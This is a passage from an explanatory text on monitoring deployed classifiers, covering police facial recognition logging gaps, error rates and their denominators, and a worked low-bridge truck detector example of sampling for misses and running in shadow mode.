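Monitoring can show how common each subgroup is in use, whether conditions have changed since the test, and which failures nobody thought to test for, but it depends on records. The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% (about 215,600) returned at least one possible match. That figure doesn't show how many of the matches were right. To work that out for each demographic group, police would have to log every search and its outcome, but CaraComp reports that inspectors found police do not always log their use of facial recognition. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that when the data protection regulator audited police forces in 2026, checks on accuracy and bias were among the areas that needed urgent attention.

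Monitoring is useful only if someone is prepared to act on the results. For example, Essex Police paused live face matching, which scans passers-by in real time, because of possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The same errors can look rare or common depending on the denominator. Bot Mutiny mentions a trial in Western Australia that scanned 1.38 million faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, but also about one for every 14 arrests. A civil liberties group disputes the error rate that the police calculated.

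False alarms are also easier to monitor than misses. At the low bridge, reviewing the warnings reveals which cars set off the sign, but a missed truck goes unrecorded unless it hits the bridge. To find misses, the operator has to check a random sample of vehicles that caused no warning. Suppose 900 cars and 100 trucks pass each day and the classifier misses 2% of the trucks. A weekly sample of 300 unwarned vehicles would contain, on average, about two missed trucks every three weeks. If the miss rate tripled, it would contain about two a week. The operator could need a month or more to be sure of the change.

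For conditions outside the operational design domain, the classifier can run in shadow mode, where it records its predictions but doesn't control the sign. If 15 trucks pass on each of ten snowy days a year, the team will have 150 new images after one winter and could reach the 228 it needs during the second. That number is enough only if the classifier gets every image right and the images aren't mostly of the same few trucks.
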